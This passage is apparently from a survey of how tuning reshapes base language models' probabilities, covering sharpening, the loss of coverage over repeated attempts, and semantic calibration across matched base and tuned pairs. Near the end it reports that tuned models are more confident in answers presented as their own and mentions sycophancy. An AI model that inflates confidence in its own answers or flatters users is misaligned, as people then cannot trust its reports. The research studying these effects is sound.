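The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence D is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. The ideal tuned distribution is therefore the original one with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/b), then rescaled to sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof to justify imitating reinforcement learning on models whose weights can't be accessed. DPO targets the same optimum, because its loss is derived by solving the formula for π\* for the reward.

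Suppose the original model gives two responses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, their rewards are 1 and 0, and b is 0.5. Multiplying the first probability by e², or about 7.39, gives 5.17, while the second stays at 0.3. Dividing both by their sum gives tuned probabilities of 0.945 and 0.055. A heavier penalty changes the probabilities less. The first rises only to 0.74 when b is 5, whereas the second falls to about one in 51,000 when b is 0.1.

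Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, exp(r/b) as the likelihood, and the tuned model as the posterior. On this reading, the old forecast is one of two factors in the tuned probabilities. Two responses with the same reward keep exactly the same probability ratio, however strong the tuning, so tuning preserves uncertainty that the reward doesn't affect.

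However, the product alone doesn't determine the two factors. A tuned probability of 0.945 could come from an original probability of 0.7 and a reward difference of 1, or from 0.5 and a difference of about 1.42. Recovering the original forecast therefore requires knowing the reward. The original model here is usually the SFT model, so removing the reward would give its distribution, not the base model's.

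The formula applies to whole responses. For a single token, it multiplies the original model's probability by the average of exp(r/b) over all the ways that model might finish the response from there, then rescales. For example, two opening words might each have a probability of 0.5, with b still at 0.5. The original model's responses get a reward of 1 in 90% of cases after the first word and in 10% after the second, and 0 otherwise. Tuning then raises the first word's probability to about 0.80, although the word itself gets no reward. A tuned model's next-token probability therefore combines how likely a word was under the original model with how high the reward tends to be after it, which may partly explain the anchor spans in tuned models' responses.

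### When a temperature can undo the change

In one special case, a single number restores the original distribution. Suppose the reward rises in step with the original log-probability, so that r(x) = a log π₀(x) for some positive a. Then

π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(1 + a/b)

Training of this kind rewards a model for giving the answer it already gave the highest probability. It only sharpens the distribution, which means it raises each probability to the same power and rescales. If the exponent is 2.5, then 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.410 and 0.049, which rescale to 0.89 and 0.11. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a temperature of 2.5 restores 0.7 and 0.3 exactly. The exponent is the same for every question, so the same temperature restores the original probabilities for all of them.

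Even here, changing the temperature undoes the sharpening exactly only when the choice takes a single token. For longer texts the results differ, because software applies temperature one token at a time, while the reward sharpens the distribution over whole responses.

Most rewards do not follow the model's own log-probability. A reward of 1 for a particular answer adds a fixed amount to its log-odds, whereas temperature multiplies them. The table shows the effect on three questions when b is 0.5 and only one of two answers earns the reward.

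| Original probability of the rewarded answer | After tuning | Temperature that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.945 | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.831 | none |

A temperature of 3.4 corrects the middle row but lowers the first to 0.78, well below its original 0.9. In the last row, the reward has reversed the order of the answers, which no temperature can undo. So success with a single temperature is evidence that tuning mostly sharpened the original distribution, while failure may only mean that the reward favoured some answers on grounds other than their probability. Both outcomes occur in practice. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports one failure, in which sampling at a temperature of 1.5 did not stop tuned models from giving near-identical survey replies.

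### How little it takes to get an assistant

If tuning reweights responses that the base model could already give, a small change to the base model's probabilities should be enough to make it behave like an assistant. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), using Llama 2 7B and an early OLMo model of the same size. Another language model compared each model's outputs with those of a conventionally instruction-tuned version, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The Llama base model won 2.4% of its comparisons.

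They then trained the base model on about a thousand example responses with the instructions removed. The resulting model won 43% of the time even though nothing in this training connects a request to its answer, apparently because the base model already makes that connection. Given an instruction, the base model assigned a higher probability to the matching response than to a good response to some other instruction in 80% of cases, compared with 77% for the instruction-tuned model. The base model fails as an assistant because it assigns even higher probabilities to text that isn't a response, such as a list of further questions.

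Training on a single narrow task also worked to some extent. A Llama model trained only to write poems from their titles won 23% of the time on general requests. When a request looked nothing like a poem title, the model mostly didn't answer in verse. Training on chess games did not help Llama.

The most direct test involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand, turned their scores into probabilities and multiplied these by the base model's, token by token:

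p(w | context) = p_base(w | context) × p_rules(w | context) / Z

This has the same form as the optimum of penalised reward, with the rule score in place of r/b. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* uses three rules, none of which refers to the instruction. The first slowly raises the probability of ending the response. The second shifts the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts (for example, the bracket that opens a formatting tag loses 4 points). The third subtracts 1.5 points from any word already used in the response. The combined model won 24.4% of the time, ten times as often as the base model alone.

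A win rate of 24% is still far below 50%, and Hewitt thinks that models trained on a single narrow task probably do not learn these particular rules. The experiment proves only that a crude reweighting can make a base model follow instructions. Developers now often mix instruction data into pretraining, so the "base" model may already have had some tuning. OLMo was included to address this concern because its developers had not deliberately added such data, and training on responses alone worked equally well for it.

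Prompting gives a different kind of evidence because it doesn't change the weights. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tried to prompt the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to reproduce the responses of their tuned versions. They measured similarity as the share of word stems that two responses have in common. On a set of open-ended questions, the best of five responses from the prompted Llama base model had a similarity of 0.33 to the tuned model's response, while the tuned model's responses had an average similarity of 0.34 to each other. On a set of controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

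The comparison favors the base model. It uses the best of five attempts for the base model and an average for the tuned model, and the most successful prompts included a summary of the response the base model was supposed to match. The experiment shows that the base model can produce the tuned model's responses, but not that it would often do so unaided.

Lake and colleagues examined what the narrowing removes. On the controversial questions, the base model's responses averaged 37 words and mostly argued either yes or no. The tuned model's responses averaged 412 words, presented both sides much more often, and were about twice as similar to each other. Each tuned response now included the variety that had been spread across the base model's responses, and what the tuned model left out was mostly unhelpful. So a model can have low entropy across samples while each sample contains plenty of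 information. But people also write unhelpful replies, so filtering them out makes the model less accurate at modeling what people write, even though it makes the model a better assistant.

### Accuracy against coverage

The choice view also predicts that much of a tuned model's advantage comes from not sampling its less likely answers, and that a base model should catch up when its own sampling is sharpened. Yang and colleagues report accuracy on science and mathematics questions that models answered after written reasoning. With temperature at 0.6 and some unlikely tokens excluded, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 78.0% and the tuned version 78.5%. At temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, the base model dropped to 63.5% and the tuned model only to 75.9%. At this size, sharper sampling gave the base model nearly all the accuracy that tuning did. It did not for Llama 3.1 8B, whose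 tuned version led by 63% to 54% even at the sharper setting.

Their results also suggest that the narrowing depends on the situation. When a model was working through a plan, its next-step branching factor was higher after a message that an event had ruled out part of the plan than after a message that all was going well. If the narrowing reflects a choice, it should ease this way when the facts change. But the effect was smaller in heavily tuned models, so part of their certainty does not change with new information.

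Selection can reduce the number of tasks a model solves when it gets many attempts at each. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 matched pairs of base and tuned models from four families on three benchmarks that require using tools over several turns. The tuned models were usually far more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models often had better coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once in a given number of attempts. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved over 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the tuned version solved 56%. The base version took the lead after fewer attempts in larger Gemma models. It needed about three attempts at 31 billion parameters, and at 4 billion it was still behind after 128.

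The breakdown by task shows where the coverage goes.

| Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, 128 attempts per task | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Pure sharpening would produce this pattern, because it amplifies whatever the base model already tended to do, including its mistakes. With an exponent of 2.5 and only two possible outcomes, sharpening raises a 70% success rate to 89% and lowers a 5% success rate to 0.06%. For the task with the 5% rate, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts drops from 99.9% to about 8%.

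The base models had help, which weakens the comparison. They ran with a simple prompt and a more lenient parser for their tool calls, while the tuned models did not, because the same help made them perform worse. Oh and colleagues also switched off the tuned models' extended reasoning for the main comparison. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning teaches agents most of what they can do, since one would expect a base model to lack the ability to use tools over several turns.

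### Where real training departs from the formula

The strongest reason for doubt is that the formula describes an optimum, which real training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to produce the ideal distribution with any setting of its weights, in which case training can only approximate it. Developers also stop training early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from where it began. Some recent recipes, such as that of the Olmo 3 models, have no penalty. The optimum of such training is collapse, and any variety remains only because training stopped first. The tuned probabilities are then not guaranteed to be the old ones multiplied by a known factor.

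The objective also only weakly penalizes making unlikely responses even rarer. In the example with probabilities 0.945 and 0.055, the highest achievable value of J is 0.85, and pushing the second response down to one in 100,000 lowers it by only 0.028, or about 3%. Under cross-entropy, if the true frequencies were 0.945 and 0.055, the same error would triple the expected loss, from 0.21 to 0.63. The difference comes from the direction of the divergence. Reward training averages over the responses the model produces, so a response it almost never produces hardly counts, while supervised training averages over the data, where that response still appears.

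Once a response is that rare, training will hardly ever sample it again, and its probability can drift as a side effect of other updates. Someone with the weights could in principle still read off the probability and correct for the reward, but if drift has changed it by an unknown factor, the resulting forecast will be wrong.

The Gemma results don't show whether the tuned model lost the ability to solve the 44% of WebShop tasks it never solved, or whether that ability is intact but suppressed. If the model fails a task in all 128 attempts, its true success rate on that task is probably below about 2.3%, but it could be 1% or one in a million. More attempts or a higher temperature would soon produce a success at 1%, but would be of little practical use at one in a million.

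## The view that the training loss decides whether calibration survives

The third view is that miscalibration after tuning comes from the training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple argue that tuning does not in itself harm calibration, and that training with a proper loss should produce calibrated probabilities, whereas reward-based training may not.

The claim covers semantic calibration, which counts all wordings of an answer together. This is surprising because cross-entropy scores one token at a time and includes nothing that identifies "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

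### Why a loss on tokens affects whole answers

Suppose a model's largest group of equivalent answers is correct only 60% of the time when the group's total probability is 70%. The model could then lower its loss with a simple rule. Whenever that total is 70%, it multiplies the probability of every answer in the group by the same number, slightly below 1, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

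Write c for the confidence, a for the accuracy and eᵗ for the multiplier. After the multiplication the probabilities sum to 1 − c + c eᵗ, so the expected loss changes by

ΔL(t) = log(1 − c + c eᵗ) − a t

The first term comes from the rescaling and applies to every question. The second applies only when the correct answer is in the largest group, which happens with frequency a. At t = 0 the slope of this curve is c − a, which is confidence minus accuracy. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the loss is lowest when the multiplier is 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 60% and saves 0.023 nats per question. The different wordings within a group keep their relative probabilities, so the rule works without information about which wording the real text uses.

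If confidence already equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no multiplier can lower the loss. This is the core of the main theorem in Nakkiran and colleagues' paper. For any model, any way of grouping answers and any distribution of questions, the model is perfectly calibrated about its top answer if and only if no rule of this kind lowers its expected loss. A rule may use a different multiplier at each level of confidence, with t between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss, and extend the result to other proper losses.

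If a model gives 70% probability to an answer that is correct 60% of the time, training with cross-entropy would lower that probability towards 60%, while training with a reward for correct answers would raise it towards 100%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a similar link between loss and calibration from a different rule, which rescales every response whose probability is above a fixed threshold. The slope of the loss again equals a measure of miscalibration, though a weaker one than ECE because it uses a single threshold. The paper also concludes that a model that never makes errors can't be calibrated in this sense. Making an assistant more truthful may therefore require some loss of calibration against the training text.

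### From the theorem to real models

The theorem shows that miscalibration and an easy gain occur together, but not that any real model is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps to show that, and they have only partial proofs of each.

They assume that pretraining achieves any reduction in loss that is easy for the model to learn. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports the weaker claim that if a small network can express a correction, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from that correction. But the theorem concerns the best network of a given size, which real training may not find.

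Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for the assumption in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They tested next-token predictions on ordinary documents using Pythia, a family of base models with copies saved throughout training. All eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, had an ECE below 0.1. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the ECE dropped early in training and then stayed low while accuracy kept improving. A model can therefore be calibrated long before it has finished learning, as one would expect if calibration depends only on the easy gains.

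The assumption may also explain why image classifiers are often overconfident even though developers train them with cross-entropy too. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers often keep training classifiers after the loss on new images starts to rise, because accuracy is still improving. Developers of language models watch the loss itself and stop before it rises.

The remaining step concerns what makes a correction easy to learn. The rule adjusts the probabilities of whole answers, but the model outputs tokens, so it has to spread the correction over them. If g(w) is the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group once the model has written w, the corrected probability of w is

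P′(w) ∝ P(w) × (1 − g(w) + g(w) eᵗ)

In the example, suppose the largest group consists of answers that mean Paris, and the multiplier is again 0.64.

| First word of the answer | Chance that the answer will be Paris | Effect on the word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 100% | falls by 14% |
| "It's" | 70% | no change |
| "Rome" | 0% | rises by 33% |

To make this correction, the model must estimate its overall confidence before it writes anything, because that confidence determines the multiplier. It must also estimate how each further word changes the chance that it will answer Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected probabilities from these estimates and the original probabilities, but they have not proved that training will find such a circuit.

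This theory predicts that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The model doesn't have to know which answer is correct, so researchers can test this condition without an answer key.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this view with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They drew 50 answers to each question from a base model, reduced each to its final answer, and trained the adapter to produce those final answers directly from the question. They repeated this on GSM8K's school mathematics problems for Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three styles of response. The model was well calibrated when the adapter could match its distribution of answers, and poorly calibrated when the adapter did badly.

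The poorly calibrated cases were the step-by-step responses and the full-sentence answers of the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. The correlation may come largely from the difference between step-by-step responses and the rest, and with 15 cases from one model family and one set of questions, we can't separate that effect from the effect of the condition itself. The smallest model is useful evidence because it failed on both measures without step-by-step reasoning.

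### Base models and their tuned versions

The main experiments are more than 650 evaluations of base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, are mathematical, and the second consists mostly of competition-level problems. The other two are TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI chose because its earlier models did poorly on them. Nakkiran and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions from each set and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for mathematics) written reasoning followed by an answer. They varied the wording of the examples in the full-sentence prompts so that the model would phrase the same answer in many ways.

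Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest. So even if a weak model gets most questions wrong, its probabilities can still reliably reflect how often it is wrong. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions, by contrast, found that larger base models are better calibrated.

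Each prompt began with five solved examples, so the results are evidence of calibration both against text of that kind and against correctness. They can't show which of the two the model's probabilities would match if the two differed.

They also concern only the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 60% and a single alternative 40%. If the top answer is right 60% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated by this measure, even if the alternative is right only 10% of the time. A model can therefore have good semantic calibration and still make large errors in the rest of the distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect calibration across all the answers, because it would require corrections that are too many and too complex for a model to learn.

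Many of the tuned models were overconfident, but most had been through both SFT and a reward-based stage. The comparison that best separates the effects of the two stages uses three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, Zephyr with SFT only, and Zephyr with SFT followed by DPO. When they answered in full sentences, the DPO version had a large calibration error, and the other two were better calibrated. This is what the theory predicts, but the comparison covers only one lineage and one training recipe.

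In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed reinforcement learning for the damage. In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, they blame instruction-tuning procedures in general. The new wording covers DPO, which is not strictly reinforcement learning, but also SFT, for which the theory predicts calibration on suitable data.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained three copies of an already tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data, one with SFT, one with DPO, and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same question. Across seven tasks, SFT reduced the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

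Xie and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned, not from the share of sampled answers that agree. For classification tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The SFT data covered all seven tasks and included these yes-or-no questions, so the model was trained directly to predict whether it was right. The result is good evidence that cross-entropy produces calibration on the kind of data it is applied to, but it doesn't show that ordinary SFT preserves a base model's existing calibration.

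The evidence also does not count against every form of reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), two versions of a tuned OLMo 2 model reached nearly the same accuracy through reinforcement learning, but the calibration error was 0.09 for the version whose reward was designed to improve calibration as well as accuracy, and 0.38 for the other. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that makes agreement among sampled answers a better guide to correctness. Calibration therefore depends on whether the objective favours accurate probabilities, rather than on whether the training is supervised or uses reinforcement learning.

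### When supervised fine-tuning does harm

Several experiments have nevertheless found that SFT damages calibration. Zhu and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B, an early Meta base model, on two collections of instructions with responses. An OpenAI model had generated the first, Alpaca, from a small set of human-written tasks, and volunteers had written the second, OpenAssistant. They measured ECE on the next token of ordinary documents, the first token of names in Wikipedia text, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

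SFT generally worsened calibration on all three tests. Training all the weights on Alpaca worsened it most, and the error usually grew with each of the three passes through the data. Training on the human-written responses worsened it less, as did training only a small adapter, where further passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. On MMLU, calibration improved during the first pass over the OpenAssistant data, perhaps because the model was getting better at following the instructions.

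By contrast, when Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to the model they had already tuned on Alpaca, the ECE stayed about the same over three passes. This is the reverse of the Mistral pattern, in which SFT did little damage and the reward-based stage did a lot. But they used an adapter for RLHF, and their SFT results show that adapters limit the damage. The model was also already miscalibrated when RLHF began. The experiment therefore can't show that RLHF would be harmless if it changed all the weights of a well-calibrated model.

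The damage from SFT is harder to explain away, and later work has also found it. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral base models using only SFT and found that calibration on MMLU got worse. They attribute this to the MMLU questions being unlike the tuning data. They cite a mathematical bound that allows more calibration error on unfamiliar data when a model's internal features are less varied, and earlier findings that fine-tuning reduces this variety.

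This explanation is compatible with the theorem, which links calibration to the loss on one distribution. Pretraining minimises the loss over a wide range of documents, so Nakkiran and colleagues can plausibly treat a base model as if it had trained on each of their question sets. They add that the model must also be able to distinguish the sets to be calibrated on several at once, which is easy here. SFT minimises the loss only on example responses, so the theory predicts that an SFT model will be calibrated on text like those responses and makes no prediction about exams, encyclopaedias or newspapers.

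The effect of synthetic data may have a similar cause. Suppose the responses in a synthetic collection use the most conventional phrasing 90% of the time, while people use it 70% of the time. A model that fits the collection perfectly will be 20 percentage points overconfident about human writing. Zhu and colleagues found that Alpaca's responses are less varied in meaning than OpenAssistant's, but they did not test whether this caused the difference in calibration.

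The argument for calibration can also fail when a model makes repeated passes over the same examples. The theorem concerns the expected loss on new text, whereas training lowers the loss on a fixed set of examples. Once a model starts to memorise a small set, its loss on new text can rise even as its training loss falls. Nakkiran and colleagues explain overconfident image classifiers this way, and it would also explain why the damage Zhu and colleagues measured grew with each pass.

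These points reconcile most of the evidence with the theory, but they also narrow its scope. A proper loss can't be expected to preserve a model's ability to predict ordinary text unless the training data include such text. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. The result fits this reading, though some of those models may also have had reward-based training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise finds that average calibration error across six matched pairs was higher after tuning.

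The theory is also harder to refute because it applies only to data that resemble the training distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it doesn't meet this requirement. This is reasonable, since web pages often repeat the misconceptions. But unless researchers decide beforehand which data count as similar, they can blame any failure on the data. The adapter test doesn't help, because it checks only whether the model can predict its own answers.

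### Step-by-step reasoning and long answers

The theory also predicts that even a base model trained only with cross-entropy will be miscalibrated when it works through a hard problem in writing. The model usually can't predict its final answer before it starts, so it can't estimate its confidence in time to adjust its first tokens.

Nakkiran and colleagues found this on both sets of mathematics problems. Base models that were calibrated when they answered at once became, surprisingly, underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many individual solutions reached a different one. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer on nearly every question and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, the confidence is 60%, but the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%. A user who reads only one solution would still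 get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

Tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems. So reward-based training doesn't always lead to overconfidence, and comparing a base model that answers directly with a tuned model that reasons first mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of reasoning.

Other results on reasoning models are mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) drew ten answers to each TriviaQA question and compared reasoning models with related models that don't reason first. The ECE was higher than in those counterparts by 0.073 and 0.015 for two reasoning models that the paper classes as SFT only, and by 0.042 for one trained with reinforcement learning only. Models that had SFT followed by reinforcement learning were better calibrated than their counterparts. The SFT results don't contradict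 Nakkiran and colleagues, who don't claim that models that reason before answering will be calibrated. The better calibration of models that had both stages is harder to explain by the training loss alone.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of long answers. It covers 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The measure of confidence in each response is the share of the other nine responses to the same prompt that reach the same conclusion. By this measure, the models were well calibrated across model families and question sets, even though their token probabilities and stated confidence were unreliable.

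Müller and colleagues present this result as an extension of Nakkiran's findings to harder reasoning. But Nakkiran's theory doesn't predict it, since most of these models have probably had reward-based training and all of them reason before answering. The result doesn't refute the theory, which allows calibration in such cases, but it suggests that agreement between answers can track correctness for reasons unrelated to a proper loss. On arithmetic problems, for instance, correct solutions all end at the same number, while mistakes can lead to many different ones.

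The measurements also differ in ways that make calibration look better. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. Agreement on a yes-or-no judgement is easier to reach than agreement on an open answer, and a model that rejected every option would be right three times out of four. Their main summary figure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be 1 even if accuracy were 20 percentage points above confidence in every bin. But they also report ECE and plots in which confidence and accuracy are well aligned, so the finding doesn't rest on the correlation alone.

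The test of long answers included no base models, because Müller and colleagues judged that base models understood the tasks too poorly, so it can't show whether tuning improved or damaged this kind of calibration. It is also weak evidence that a tuned model still models the distribution of text. If wrong answers tend to differ from each other and correct ones tend to agree, agreement among answers can be a good sign of correctness even when the model's probabilities no longer match how people write.

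## How far answer probabilities drift from accuracy after tuning

The overconfidence of tuned models became widely known in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and published reliability diagrams for the model before and after tuning. The questions came from part of MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exam questions that Zhu and colleagues also used. The diagrams compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D with how often those options were correct. The points followed the diagonal, where probability equals accuracy, closely before tuning but not after it.

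*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) includes a quick test of a model trained with RLHF. The model at first looked very badly calibrated, but a single change of temperature largely corrected this. Overconfidence also varies a good deal between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tests calibration on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers that the older GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

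Few developers have published such plots since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration. They acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases, and their check doesn't cover the newest models. The evidence on recent tuning therefore comes mostly from outside researchers. These researchers need both models in a matched pair, so they work mainly with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

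### Six matched pairs

The most useful recent measurement is in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense. They tested six matched pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. They first gave each model the question as plain text ending in "Answer:" and recorded its probabilities for the four letters. They then tested the tuned models again in the chat template, starting the assistant's reply with "Answer:" so that a letter would come next. This separates the effect of the new weights from the effect of the chat format.

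On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The changes varied widely around these averages.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | Error rate, tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
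| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

The error rates in the last column help explain the spread. If a model gives 100% to every answer it picks, its ECE equals its error rate. For the tuned Gemma models, the two are almost equal. ECE is between 80% and 90% of the error rate for the Qwen models, and a little over half for the Llama models. Within each family, the larger and smaller models have similar ratios. So the larger tuned models have lower ECE mainly because they make fewer mistakes, not because their probabilities better indicate which answers are wrong. The differences between families may come from their tuning recipes, but the experiment can't confirm that.

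(The paper describes these scores as covering all four options, but the printed values fit only the option the model picked. The tuned Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 at 58% accuracy. Averaged over four options, a question can contribute at most 0.5 if the model gets it wrong and 0.25 if it gets it right, so the score could not exceed 0.36.)

The template accounts for about a sixth of the total rise in ECE on average, but roughly half in the two Llama models. Most of the average rise therefore remains when a tuned model is given the question as a plain document. This is evidence against the idea that the template alone switches the model from predicting text to acting as an assistant. But an exam question resembles the requests in tuning data even without the template, so the result provides little evidence about how the same model behaves in the middle of a newspaper article.

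### What the probability of a letter can show

Multiple-choice tests measure only a small part of how a model predicts text. Each question has one scored token with four likely candidates, whereas a page of prose has hundreds of tokens, each drawn from the whole vocabulary. Calibrated letter probabilities don't guarantee that a model predicts novels well, and a model that puts nearly 100% on every letter it picks could still do so.

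Reading a letter's probability as the strength of a belief is also risky. The tuned Gemma 3 4B gives nearly 100% to answers that are right 58% of the time. Read as beliefs, these probabilities would mean that the model is nearly certain even of its wrong answers. On the view that tuning turns a forecast into a choice, they mean only that the model would pick the same letter if asked again.

Even when a tuned model's probabilities are too high, they may still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that adding the same amount to every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a very overconfident model can still score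 well. Before Xie and colleagues trained their tuned Qwen model further, it was overconfident but still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.806. Further SFT raised the AUROC to 0.879, so the original probabilities had not reflected all the information available to the model.

A belief about a fact should also not depend much on the question's wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this on Llama 2 7B and its chat version, using a thousand questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They drew twelve answers to each question, either all from one wording or two from each of six paraphrases, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied. For the chat model, using six paraphrases raised the AUROC of this measure from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.68 to 0.73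 on Natural Questions. The base model gained less than 0.01 on either set, but its AUROC was higher than the chat model's throughout.

Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers came from rewording the question. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, the share on TriviaQA was 38% for the chat model and 34% for the base model. On Natural Questions it was 32% for the chat model and 26% for the base model. Chance alone would give about 17%. With six paraphrases, the two models hardly differed. Cox and colleagues suggest that tuning may make a model overfit to particular wordings.

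Sharpening could produce the same pattern without any overfitting. Suppose a base model gives answer A 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another, and otherwise answers B. The wording then explains only 1% of the variation in its answers. If tuning makes the model always give its likelier answer, it will answer A to the first wording and B to the second. The wording now explains all of the variation, even though the model is responding to the same small difference as before. If so, pooling answers across paraphrases helps the chat model because it recovers some of the uncertainty that sharpening hides. The comparison covers only one old matched pair, so it can't show which explanation is right.

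### Confidence in its own answers and in the user's

Researchers can also ask a model directly how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense asked whether an answer was correct and took the probability of the word "true", asked for a percentage, and asked for a rating on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". They asked about each of the four MMLU options separately. In one version the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had already given it, and in the other in the user's message.

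The tuned models were more confident in the same option when it appeared as their own answer. Their confidence was higher by an average of 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 when measured by percentages and 27 when measured on the verbal scale. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* calls this an ownership bias. The table gives the average ECE for the six pairs.

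| Measure of confidence | Base model | Tuned model, own answer | Tuned model, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Verbal scale | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The effect also appears in GPT-5.2, where the difference in confidence ranged from 8 to 22 points depending on the measure. Sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. Users can lower the average error on all three measures simply by moving the answer into their own message. On the verbal scale, the tuned models then do better than their base models.

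The multiple-choice design probably exaggerates the problem. A tuned model picks the right option far more often than one time in four, so it is reasonable to trust an answer more if the model really gave it. Here the researchers planted every option, and three out of four were wrong. The prompts also differ slightly in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". But the effect persists on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, where the models judged a single answer of their own. The average difference in confidence in these tests ranged from 8 to 20 points.

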